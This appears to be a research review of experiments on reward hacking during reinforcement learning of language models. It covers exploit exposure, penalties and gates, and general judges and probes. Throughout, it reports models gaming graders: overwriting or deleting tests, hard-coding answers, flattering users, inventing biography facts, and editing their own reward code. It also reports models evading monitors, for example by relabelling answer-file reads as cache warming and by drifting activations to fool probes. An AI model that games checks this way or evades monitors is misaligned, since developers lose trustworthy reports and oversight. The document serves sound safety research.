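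Before training, they measured how often the model produced each kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these together gives what they call the exposure of the exploit, which is the number of rewards it can expect to earn at each step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the exploit × share of those that earn reward

In one run, 2.58% of the starting model's answers were a lone brace, which the judge accepted 69% of the time. "Thought process:" appeared in only 0.56% of answers, but the judge accepted those answers 86% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the exposure, or expected number of accepted answers per step, was about 4.6 for the brace and about 1.2 for "Thought process:". Use of the brace rose sharply first, at step 40.

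The main experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs against seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as taken up when its share of the test answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. At least one exploit was taken up in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in 6 of these runs, and ranking by the model's starting rate alone did so in 2. Acceptance rate did better at the easier task of separating exploits that were taken up from those that weren't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937, against 0.974 for exposure.

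Exposure also predicted how soon an exploit took off. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps required, and in the main runs no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took off. The original model used the exploits far too rarely to reach that level. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers used any of the 14 exploits under study, and three runs that started without added examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on examples of the exploits first, much as Ward and colleagues did.

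With a gate, the formula must also be multiplied by the share of exploit uses that the detector misses. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, this share is zero for always-passing tests and one for the other two exploits. At the starting rates, removed checks would earn about 16 rewards per step and altered problems about 8, so removed checks should spread first, as they did. This is only one case, and Lyu and colleagues did not test the formula with a separate detector. The formula also explains why an exploit can be available to the model and still do no harm during a run. With as many answers per step as in Ward and colleagues' experiment, an exploit that appears in one in 10,000 answers would need about 3,000 steps to earn 300 rewards, unless something else made it more common.

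Lyu and colleagues also tested a partial gate on a small scale. They repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one exploit completely and left the rest to the judge, and in every run the model took up an exploit that the rule did not cover. In two runs, the rule blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the model took up the same exploit as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the exploit that had originally taken over, which delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps. Exposure had correctly predicted the new exploit in one of these two runs. In the other, the exploit with the highest remaining exposure did not become more common because the judge accepted it only about as often as an average answer, and one with slightly lower exposure took over instead.

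These four runs are a useful check on Ward and colleagues' result because they were not selected for having a gate that failed. But they come from runs in which the model had already learned to cheat, and fine-tuning had supplied 14 exploits, so the model had plenty of alternatives. With fewer exploits within reach, blocking one might delay the next for longer, or the model might never find another.

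Exposure is a poor guide to what happens after the first exploit takes over. In the run with the lone brace, "Thought process:" began spreading quickly at step 170 and had replaced the brace by step 300. Once most answers in a group use the same exploit, another exploit can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. A gated model could plausibly also start with a common exploit that the detector sometimes catches, then switch to a rarer one that the detector never catches. A low hack rate early in training would then be weak evidence that the rate will be low at the end.

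Difficult problems made exploitation much more likely. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In 7 pairs the model took up an exploit only on the hard problems, and the reverse never happened. Few other answers to a hard problem earn reward, so an accepted hack has a larger advantage, by their estimate about 2.6 times that on an easy problem. An exploit that the detector misses therefore matters most on problems the model rarely solves. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems to training can reduce reward hacking.

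The training procedure also affects how soon hacking becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs, most of them in an environment based on the LeetCode one, and measured the step at which half of the answers were hacks. Models that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. Sampling more answers per prompt could speed this up, probably because the model was then more likely to produce a rare hack. Starting with the easiest problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

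Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure on each problem, and estimates from a few real runs how a reward for one answer changes the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it predicted the typical onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. They used it to choose four problem orderings, which delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones. Because the simulator puts all hacks in one category, it can predict when hacking will dominate but not which exploit the model will use. A developer could use such an ordering alongside a gate to delay exploits that the detector misses, although Deng and colleagues did not combine the two.

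One of their environments also shows why the starting rate can mislead. The prompt includes a few example tests, and a program that passes only those still earns full reward. Early in training, most programs that passed only those tests were wrong attempts at the problem that happened to fit the examples. Programs that stored the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually dominated, probably because the model can reuse that strategy on almost any problem, whereas each wrong attempt fits only its own problem.

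The result differs from Lyu and colleagues' but is compatible with it. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, where all exploits share a model, problems and learning rate, while Deng and colleagues compared when hacking began in runs that differed in these respects. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), based on the company's experience of reinforcement learning in many domains, similarly proposes that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards.

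Some models find few of the exploits open to them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which a research group built to study how hacking emerges. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the group expected. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily after fine-tuning on hacks. Qwen 3 models did learn to hack in Ward and colleagues' experiment and in Wong and colleagues' environment, so the outcome must also depend on the environment and on earlier training.

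### Looking for missed exploits before training

Lyu and colleagues' method needs a list of exploits to measure, and a developer has no such list for unlabelled exploits. Sampling the model's answers can reveal some of them. An exposure of 1.92 in their setup corresponds to at least 30 uses of the exploit in 4,000 answers. In Countdown-Code, 500 answers from the starting model would contain about eight removed checks and four altered problems. A developer who read the rewarded answers in such a sample would probably find both exploits before training. But they would have to recognise wrong answers that earned reward, which is easy in an arithmetic game and much harder in a long programming task.

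Sampling won't reveal exploits that are still very rare. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* estimates their rates by importance sampling, which makes an exploit artificially common and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to produce it unaided. To do this, the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits and begin the original model's answers with the copy's reasoning. Early in training, the estimates are too low by orders of magnitude. The method also needs examples of the exploits, so it can show whether a labelled exploit is becoming a danger but cannot uncover an unlabelled one.

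A developer who discovers a missed exploit can add it to the detector and train again. Ward and colleagues did not run this second round, in which altering the problem would have been the main exploit still open. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports simulations in which new rules repeatedly close the loopholes a model has found in settings such as drug patents and credit cards. In five environments, the number of loopholes kept growing over 100 rounds. Many of the new rules addressed the visible form of an exploit, and the model found ways to satisfy their wording while keeping the underlying mechanism. In Countdown-Code, all three exploits work because the model supplies the test, numbers and target used to grade it. Grading the expression against the original files would remove all three without a detector.

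## Tests of whether a penalty carries over to other tasks

The experiments so far measured cheating on the tasks the model trained on, where an exploit that the detector misses keeps earning reward. Testing the model on new tasks, with no further training, removes that incentive and shows only the habits it learned in training. If penalising one exploit makes a model less inclined to cheat in general, it should also cheat less on the new tasks, including in ways that no detector flagged.

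### A penalty that covered every exploit in training

Khalifa and colleagues found the clearest effect of this kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown-Code with the discounted rewards described earlier, then tested it on two other sets of programming problems. HumanEval problems require short Python functions that match a description, and LeetCodeDataset problems are harder and competition-style. After training without a penalty, hacks made up 38% of the model's passing solutions on HumanEval and 14% on LeetCodeDataset. Larger penalties consistently lowered these rates, down to 15% and 3%.

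In these tests the model could see up to three test cases for each problem, and the rest were hidden. A language-model judge, GPT-5-nano, counted a solution as a hack if it copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. For instance, one problem asks for the largest number below n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a function that always returns 1. The judge did not count ordinary bugs that happened to pass the visible tests.

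The penalty applied to every hack in Countdown-Code, since a file comparison catches them all. Those hacks did not include hard-coding the answers to visible tests, because each Countdown prompt is a single puzzle with no hidden cases, so the model cannot pass by memorising some cases and failing others. The penalty therefore reduced hard-coding even though the detector had never been applied to an example of it. This reduction occurred even though a hack still earned more reward than an honest failure under the largest discount.

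Even with the penalty, the model hacked about five times as often on HumanEval as it did before any training on Countdown-Code, when its hack rate was 3%. Some of this increase may come from the earlier fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, which also generally raised hack rates. The evidence shows that a penalty limited the spread of cheating to new tasks, which is a weaker result than removing an existing tendency.

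The hack rate could also fall without any drop in cheating, because Khalifa and colleagues divide the number of hacks by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, so more honest passes would lower it. For this to explain the whole fall on HumanEval, the penalised model would have had to pass about 2.5 times as often as the unpenalised one, which is impossible if the unpenalised model passed more than 40% of the time. Errors by the judge are a smaller concern, since it agreed with human labels on 86% of the unpenalised model's HumanEval solutions and 90% of its LeetCode solutions. The results have no error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

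### The same environment with a partial detector

Ward and colleagues ran a similar test on the Qwen3-8B models from their partial-detector experiment, in which the penalised model stopped using always-passing tests but learned to remove the check. They adapted HumanEval and LeetCode problems so that the prompt and the two files closely resembled Countdown-Code, and let the models edit the tests. The table gives the percentage of answers that used each exploit. The ranges are one standard error over three training runs, and the starting model has no range because they evaluated it once.

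| Test set and exploit | Starting model | Trained without a penalty | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: always-passing tests | 0.5 | 26.3 ± 9.4 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| HumanEval: hard-coded answers | 0.8 | 2.7 ± 0.9 | 3.0 ± 1.8 |
| HumanEval: replaced tests | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.8 ± 1.2 |
| HumanEval: deleted tests | 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.9 ± 0.4 |
| HumanEval: other edits | 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.9 |
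| LeetCode: always-passing tests | 0.0 | 19.2 ± 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.2 |
| LeetCode: hard-coded answers | 8.8 | 31.2 ± 1.4 | 28.8 ± 10.3 |
| LeetCode: replaced tests | 1.7 | 7.1 ± 1.6 | 9.6 ± 3.3 |
| LeetCode: deleted tests | 0.2 | 1.9 ± 1.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| LeetCode: other edits | 0.8 | 3.5 ± 3.3 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |

Always-passing tests almost vanished from the HumanEval and LeetCode answers, although nothing penalised them there, so the model had learned to avoid this exploit outside the arithmetic puzzles too. The other exploits did not show the same drop. Their combined share of HumanEval answers was 2.9% without a penalty and 6.9% with one. On LeetCode it was 43.7% without a penalty and 38.9% with one, compared with 11.5% for the starting model.

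Total hack rates fell from about 29% to 7% on HumanEval and from 63% to 39% on LeetCode. The drop in always-passing tests accounts for all of the fall on HumanEval and four fifths of the fall on LeetCode. A developer who measured only the total would miss this and might conclude that the penalty had made the model more honest in general.

The penalised model hard-coded on LeetCode even though hard-coding earned no reward in Countdown-Code. This behaviour probably grew along with the cheating that did earn reward, which in the penalised runs was mostly removing the check. Removing the check could have taught the model to satisfy the tests by any available means.

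Three runs are too few to establish that the penalty had no effect on hard-coding. The 2.4-point difference on LeetCode has a standard error of about 10 points, so the data would fit a true fall of 20 points or a rise of nearly 20. They fit less well with a proportional fall as large as the one Khalifa and colleagues measured on LeetCode, which would have brought hard-coding down to about 7%. The results for always-passing tests are much firmer, especially on LeetCode, where the 18.8-point gap is many times its standard error.

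The penalty did protect honest performance. On HumanEval, the penalised models solved 70.7% of problems, compared with 44.6% for the unpenalised models and 60.5% for the starting model. On LeetCode, they passed an average of 25.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 19.5% for the unpenalised models and 28.7% for the starting model.

### Exploits that were absent from training

In both of these studies, training without a penalty led to heavy cheating on the new tasks. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, which compared several detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B on 256 small software repositories with eight kinds of loophole. Some repositories had tests that the model could edit, and others left files with the expected answers where the model's program could read them. Flagged answers received no reward. They then tested the trained models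 on new tasks with two kinds of loophole that training had not included: data leaked in an encoded environment variable (a setting that a program can read while it runs) and old snapshots hidden in the project.

Two of the penalties kept hacking close to zero throughout training. One used a judge that read the code without the model's reasoning or comments. The other checked the running program for actions such as reading data files or interfering with the tests. A third penalty, which used a judge that read the whole answer, including the reasoning, failed. The model began to describe reading the stored answers as warming up a cache, and the judge's recall fell below 1%.

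On the new loopholes, the models trained with the two successful penalties never hacked. The model trained without a penalty hacked in 26.2% of answers, and the one whose judge had failed in 27.7%. The successfully penalised models also solved more of these tasks honestly (54.1% and 51.4%, compared with 42.4% for the unpenalised model), so a general drop in performance does not explain their lack of hacking.

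These results do not show that penalising old exploits pushed down new ones, because the starting model never used the new exploits either. Lu and colleagues also tried filtering with the same checks on the running program. The filtered model never hacked on the new tasks, even though filtering does not push a model away from flagged behaviour. A simpler explanation is that both gates stopped the model from learning to look for answer files, so it had no such habit to bring to the new tasks. This may be just as useful to a developer, provided the detector works before hacking becomes common.

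The new exploits also closely resembled the old ones. At least four of the eight kinds of training repository left test data where the program could access it, and a hidden snapshot is another place to find it. The checks on the running program recognised all 731 hacks that the models produced on the new tasks. The snapshot exploit was therefore new to the model, but the detector could already recognise it, unlike an exploit that the detector misses. The experiment had 20 runs across about as many conditions, and the published intervals reflect differences between tasks, so they do not show how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

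A further run suggests that it matters when the reward for hacking is removed. Lu and colleagues took a model that had already learned to hack under the failed judge and trained it for 80 more steps while repairing the environments so that its exploits stopped working. Successful hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. At least part of that drop came from the repairs themselves, because an exploit that fails the tests doesn't count as a hack. On 120 separate tasks with unrepaired loopholes, the model still hacked in 85.7% of answers, and on the new kinds of loophole it hacked in 24.2%. Repair is not a penalty, but both remove the reward for a hack, and in this run the drop in hacking barely carried over to tasks where the hack still worked.

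### Training away milder forms of gaming

An earlier experiment also removed gaming after the model had learned it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language-model assistants on a series of environments that allowed increasingly serious gaming. In an early one, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The last environment, which they used only for testing, let the model edit the code that computed its own reward. Models trained on all the earlier environments edited this code in well under 1% of trials.

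Denison and colleagues then retrained a model not to game the early environments. Afterwards, the model edited the reward code less often but did not stop. This is evidence of some carry-over between exploits as different on the surface as flattering a user and rewriting a reward function. But the behaviour was so rare that the size of the reduction is hard to judge. The retraining also covered only the milder gaming, so the model may have retained what it learned in the later environments. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series of environments did not prevent the tampering either.

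### Larger penalties and growing lists of rules

If a penalty fails to generalise, a developer might try a larger one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests this in simulated institutions, where a model proposes a plan and earns points for the plan's outcome. In a social-media setting, a plan gains points for views and loses 10 if the platform removes the content or 100 if it suspends the account. The experimenters multiplied all these losses by factors from 0 to 20 in 32 settings based on real regulations. They then counted how many loopholes the model had rediscovered among those that regulators later closed.

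With the original losses, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. Larger losses delayed the first discovery, but the share eventually found stayed largely flat, and the model still found most of the loopholes at 20 times the original losses. Unlike the gates in the coding experiments, these penalties apply to bad outcomes rather than detected exploits. But like a missed exploit, a loophole that never leads to removal or suspension draws no penalty, however large the multiple.

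The growing lists of rules described earlier, from the same simulations, are closer to a gate because any plan that breaks a rule earns zero. The policy can read these rules, so it has an easier task than a model facing a hidden detector. Over 100 rounds, the airline-ticket setting accumulated 65 loopholes and 54 rules, while a setting based on the salary cap in professional basketball produced only 12 of each. The rules did reduce what the loopholes earned. In four of the five settings, the best scores peaked early and then declined.

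Training under these growing rules also changed behaviour in unfamiliar settings, but in the opposite direction from what a developer would want. A model trained only on settings based on real regulations found more of the loopholes planted in invented settings than models trained directly on those settings. The best version was ahead by more than 15 percentage points. Training had repeatedly closed the loopholes the model found and rewarded it for finding others, and this skill carried over. The comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training as a whole, and it relies on language models to simulate the institutions and match the loopholes.

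*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a better outcome from adding penalties during training. Its method, Dynalize, adds penalties for newly discovered bad behaviour to a reward model trained on people's preferences. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and gave better answers than the reward model alone. Each penalty is added only after the behaviour has appeared, so it cannot prevent the first instances. Each run covered a single task, so the results don't show whether penalties discovered on one task would help on another.

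### What separates the results

Hard-coding fell in one Countdown-Code study and not in the other, most likely because the detectors differed in coverage. Khalifa and colleagues penalised every hack, so no form of cheating kept its full reward. Ward and colleagues left two exploits unpenalised, and the model learned one of them. Rewarding one exploit can make a model more willing to cheat in general, which can cancel the effect of penalising another. But the two studies also used different models, penalties and ways of counting hacks, and neither varied the detector's coverage alone.

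Carry-over also depends on how similar the exploits are. Always-passing tests remained rare on new problems because the exploit was the same, and reading a hidden snapshot closely resembles reading an exposed answer file. Evidence for carry-over between less similar exploits is weaker, although *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector trained in one domain can help suppress exploits in others.

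The test harness, meaning the files and instructions that give the model a task and its tests, also affects what carries over. Both Countdown-Code studies tested models on new problems in a two-file format much like the one used in training. Ward and colleagues took a model that had learned to hack during routed training and tested it in five less similar formats before deleting the separate parameters. In four formats, its hack rate was within about two percentage points of the starting model's. In the fifth, where the model could see the tests but not edit them, it hard-coded answers to LeetCode problems 40.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the starting model.

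Cheating learned in one format may not appear in another, with or without a penalty. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, for example, neither the penalised models nor the model trained without a penalty ever exploited the encoded environment variable. A low hack rate on a new task is evidence of carry-over only if an unpenalised model from the same starting point does hack on that task.

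## Experiments with general detectors that were never shown the exploit

Detectors built for particular exploits don't stop the model from learning others. A detector for cheating in general might catch more of them. A judge given a broad description of cheating could flag an exploit that the description doesn't mention, and a probe trained on examples of lying could respond to anything that lying has in common with overwriting a test.

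Wong and colleagues ran the fullest test of this idea. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with a general probe and a general judge in each, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. In December 2025, they published a first version of the coding environment in a blog post, with preliminary comparisons of several gates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a stage of the work that also included a medical environment, and the current version adds a third, in which the model writes biographies.

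### What the model could exploit and what the detectors knew

The coding environment is the LeetCode one, where a program can replace the run_tests() function that grades it. In the medical environment, the model answers patients' questions from a health website, and each question comes with a physician's answer. Wong and colleagues added a leading question to each, suggesting a correct diagnosis half the time and a wrong one otherwise. For instance, a patient who asks how everyday habits affect teeth might add that smoking surely strengthens the gums. An answer that agrees with the physician gets a reward of 1.0, a wrong answer that agrees with the patient gets 0.5, and any other wrong answer gets 0.

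Wong and colleagues call this flattery a suboptimal strategy because a correct answer always receives more reward, but flattery still yields a high reward for a weak model. A model that agreed with every suggestion would receive 1.0 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.75 on average, while Qwen3-4B at first answered only about 25% of the training questions correctly. Because the model already agreed with some wrong suggestions before training, the experimenters track the hack rate in this environment instead of counting hacked runs.

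The biography reward adds up scores for detail, accuracy and writing quality. One language model lists the checkable claims in a biography, and a second, the checker, compares them with the opening of the person's Wikipedia page. The detail score reaches its maximum at 15 claims. Wong and colleagues created the loophole by doubling the weight on detail. With equal weights, the trained model made about six claims per biography, and the checker found support for half of them. With the doubled weight, it made about 14, and the checker found support for 11%. These shares understate accuracy because the checker rejects true claims that the Wikipedia excerpt omits, but Wong and colleagues still found many invented dates, names and places.

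The table gives each detector's performance on labelled answers before the gated runs began, at the thresholds that Wong and colleagues tried first.

| Detector | What it had to go on | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding probe | Examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance | 51% | 9.6% |
| Coding judge | A general description of cheating and of the grader | 67.3% | 3.5% |
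| Medical probe | Examples of flattery | 18% | 10.4% |
| Medical judge | A general description of cheating and of the grader | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Biography probe | Examples of invented facts | 62% | 27.1% |
| Biography judge | A general description of cheating and of the grader | 29.4% | 25.4% |

None of these detectors was shown the exploit in its own environment, but some were given strong hints. The medical and biography probes were trained on examples, from other sources, of the behaviour their environments reward. Wong and colleagues also told the medical judge that the grader gives some credit for matching the patient's framing, which comes close to naming the exploit. The coding probe had the least help, because its examples contained no overwritten tests and its threshold came entirely from the other datasets. The other detectors needed labelled answers from the same environment to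 set their thresholds.

### Accuracy before training and success during it

In the coding environment, a penalty based on either detector gave little protection, and most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before training but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

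Wong and colleagues tested whether low accuracy was to blame. They simulated detectors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by flipping 10%, 30% and 50% of the true labels at random. A model cannot learn to exploit these errors, because they follow no pattern. The simulated detector with 70% accuracy matched or beat both the judge (85.7% accurate on its validation set) and the probe (76% accurate) at suppressing hacking and improving performance.

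This looks odd given the break-even calculation. The next table applies that calculation to each detector, again with a penalty of 3 and a model that solves 35% of the problems.

| Detector | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 2.00 | 0.05 |
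| Judge | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Deception probe | 1.97 | 1.26 |

A hack is worth more than twice as much as an honest attempt with the 70% detector, but almost the same with the judge, so the judge should have given better results.

Part of the answer is that the experiment only compares detectors with one another. Most runs with the judge or the probe ended in hacking, so a simulated detector could match them while hacking remained profitable. The calculation and the experiment would conflict only if the 70% detector had reliably prevented hacking, which Wong and colleagues do not claim.

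The table also shows the judge's performance before training. The judge's recall depends on the form of the hack, whereas the simulated detector catches 70% of hacks whatever their form, much like the random audits in Moya and colleagues' work. If training moved the model towards hacks that the judge caught only 30% of the time, an average hack would be worth 2.6, and the judge would be far worse than the simulated detector.

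Some of the 70% detector's success at suppressing hacks may also come from its higher recall, rather than from the randomness of its errors. It catches more hacks than the judge or the probe, and its overall accuracy is lower only because it raises so many false alarms. A simulated detector with the judge's error rates, 67.3% recall and 3.5% false positives, would isolate the effect of patterned errors, but Wong and colleagues do not report one.

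The comparison of judges comes closer to a controlled test. GLM 5.1, a larger language model, had 85.2% accuracy, 67.0% recall and 4.2% false positives on validation, nearly the same as the standard judge, Qwen3 235B. Any calculation based on these rates would predict about the same outcome for both. But the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and left less hacking. Letting a judge reason before it answered helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

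The detector loses accuracy largely because the model learns to evade it. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. When Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three other judges not used in training, those judges' accuracy had also fallen, by 30% to 34%. Judges from different developers evidently share some weaknesses, so checking the result with a second judge might give false reassurance.

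The model evaded the probe in two stages. At first it hacked in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning. After hacking had become common, the model's internal activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues call this change representation drift and measure it as the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the original model, using identical text. In the coding runs with the standard probe penalty, the drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was greatest at the layer that the probe read and a nearby one, and absent from a much earlier layer.

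The order of these stages matters for unlabelled exploits. The first stage also occurred with the hand-built partial detectors, which never flagged certain words or edits. A general detector has blind spots too, though unintentional ones, and a model can find them without changing how it represents its answers.

### How strong the signal should be

A gate can be lenient or severe, and Wong and colleagues tested whether more severity helps. They measure the strength of a gate's signal as the average size of the penalty relative to the ordinary reward, over the first 20 steps and so before hacking takes hold:

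signal strength = average of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for correctness|)

The experiments varied the gate in three ways. The gate could be a filter, a fixed penalty or a penalty proportional to the detector's score. The penalty's weight could be 0.5, 1 or 2 times the correctness reward. The threshold for a flag could also be lower, which catches more hacks but raises more false alarms.

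Stronger signals suppressed hacking better, with a correlation of −0.65 between signal strength and the share of hacked runs across the detector settings. Light penalties and strict thresholds had no visible effect, and the model learned to hack without first needing to evade the detector.

The break-even calculation accounts for this quite well. At half weight, a flag subtracts 1.5 from the reward, so a hack would still earn 2.0 even if the detector made no errors, more than the 1.55 that an honest attempt earns at a 35% solve rate. At double weight, a flag subtracts 6. With the deception probe's recall of 51% and false-positive rate of 9.6%, an average hack then earns 0.44 and an honest attempt 0.97, so the probe should discourage hacking at this weight even though it is too weak to do so at the standard weight. But the calculation wrongly treats these rates as fixed, since a heavier penalty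 also gives the model more to gain by escaping the probe. The drift data suggest the same, but the correlation between signal strength and drift was only −0.24.

At the strongest setting, a proportional penalty with double weight, 40% of the runs degenerated, meaning that correctness collapsed without any recognised hacking. In most of these runs, the model began giving answers that made no attempt at the problem. The detector gave these answers low scores, so they received more reward than honest failures that triggered a false alarm, and GRPO reinforced them until the model produced little else. In one such run, nearly all the answers the detector flagged before the collapse were honest.

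The earlier calculation on false alarms predicted this retreat from honest attempts. A proportional penalty makes it more likely because it lowers the reward for almost every answer. At double weight, the average penalty was about as large as the reward for a correct program, so the model learned mainly from the detector. The problem was rare outside such settings. Of the 670 training runs in the whole study, 12 degenerated, and two of those were unrelated to a detector penalty.

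Filtering gives the weakest signal, and its results were mixed. With the probe as detector, it eliminated representation drift, probably because a flagged answer drops out of the comparison, so the update never favours an answer for scoring lower than a flagged one. The model still learned to hack in the ways that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge as detector, filtering had no advantage over a penalty.

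A detector can get worse during training even when the model hacks little or not at all. In one run with a low threshold, the probe flagged about 60% of the answers early on, all of them false alarms, since the model never hacked. Over 400 steps the flags almost disappeared as the activations drifted. Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a stored set of hacks from other runs, and it caught 89% of them before the run but only 48% afterwards. Judged by the model's outputs alone, the run was a complete success, but the detector would have been much weaker if a new exploit had appeared later. This is a particular risk for a developer who relies on a general detector to catch exploits that nobody has found yet.

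### Easier problems

Changing the training problems requires no detector, so it could in principle work against any exploit, known or unknown. Wong and colleagues built three sets of 992 LeetCode problems and used the same test problems for all three. The model initially solved 20% of the standard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set.

Without any gate, all ten runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easy set. If difficulty had no effect, the four clean runs would all land in the easy set about 4% of the time, so this comparison is suggestive but weak evidence by itself. The timing is stronger evidence, because hacking began about 70 steps later on the easy set, a difference far too large for chance. Gated runs also hacked less often on easier problems.

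To check whether the easy problems had only postponed hacking, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs without a gate, from 400 to 800 steps. The final hack rates barely changed. Among runs that did hack, models trained on the easy set also solved about four percentage points more of the test problems.

Average rewards cannot explain the effect on ungated runs, because a successful hack earns as much as a correct solution without the risk of failing. A better explanation, which also fits Lyu and colleagues' results on hard problems, is that a hack has a larger advantage when few other answers in its group earn reward. Suppose one of sixteen answers is a hack. If three others are correct, roughly the average for the standard set, the hack's advantage is 1.73. If eight others are correct, as on the easy set, its advantage is 0.88, and the update also reinforces eight correct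 answers instead of three.

Easier problems also make a mediocre detector more useful. At a solve rate of 49% instead of 35%, the required gap between recall and false-positive rate falls from 65 to 51 points. The standard coding judge meets this lower requirement as long as its accuracy doesn't drop. But a developer can't always choose easy problems, because a model learns little from tasks it has already mastered.

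### Improved designs in the other two environments

Wong and colleagues then applied lessons from the coding runs to medical answers and biographies. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard training questions with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable model for the judges and from a penalty to filtering for the probes. The table shows the change in the hack rate compared with ungated training.

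| Environment and detector | First design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both improved medical designs reduced flattery to the level of models trained without the loophole. The probe design lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge design did not lower it. Each change contributed to the result.

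The medical probe achieved this despite being poor at telling flattering answers from others. At its lower threshold, it flagged 75% of the flattering answers but also 48.1% of the others. A filter based on it keeps a quarter of the flattering answers and about half of the rest, so it roughly halves the relative influence of flattery but also discards about half of the useful training data. Easier questions must have helped too, since the model could initially answer 56% of them instead of 25%.

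In the biography environment, the improved judge worked but the improved probe did not. The judge kept the model to about six claims per biography, and the checker found support for 32% of them, up from 23% before training but below the 49% for models trained with equal weights. Wong and colleagues found that this result required both the lower threshold and the more capable judge. With the probe, the model still made about 13 claims per biography, and only 11% had support. The probe missed most of the invented claims that emerged during training. Easier subjects and filtering, which had helped elsewhere, made its results slightly worse.

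A general detector can suppress an exploit it has never seen in that environment, and in three of these four cases it did so almost completely. It is less clear how far this applies to exploits that nobody knows about. Wong and colleagues chose the lower probe thresholds using labelled answers from the environment itself, though they suggest that a developer could instead use the false-alarm rate in the first 15 to 20 steps, before hacking begins. They also chose a flattery probe for an environment that rewards flattery. Someone who did not know what to expect might have picked the hallucination probe, and nobody has tested how the detectors perform when mismatched in this way. Wong and colleagues list better detectors that need less knowledge of the target behaviour as an open problem.

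Wong and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims over time. In an ICML abstract, they reported that the improved designs reduced hacking across seeds from 70–100% to 0%. In the current abstract, they report a reduction to the level before training, and only for some of the designs. They also conclude that no method eliminated reward hacking without affecting performance.

### How much labelled examples would add

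For comparison, Wong and colleagues trained a second coding probe on the target exploit, using answers from three ungated runs that had ended in hacking. It was 93.5% accurate and caught 92.1% of the hacks in its test data. Used as a penalty, it suppressed hacking both when they repeated those three runs and in seven runs with new seeds. But in the new runs the activations drifted by an average of −0.32, at least as much as with the general probe. Labels solved the immediate problem of suppressing hacking, but they did not stop the detector from gradually weakening.

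Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to filter every true hack out of the updates, but four out of ten runs still ended in hacking. Correct programs that also replaced the tests did not count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and earned full reward. The model learned from these programs to replace the tests, and when it did so on problems it could not solve, the result was a hack.

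Here one behaviour clearly strengthens another, even though the gate blocks the second completely. This also suggests that less precise detectors have an advantage. A judge or probe that flags every replaced test, even when the program works, would remove the source of the habit, although its flags on working programs would count as false alarms in validation. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with a detector that flags too much.

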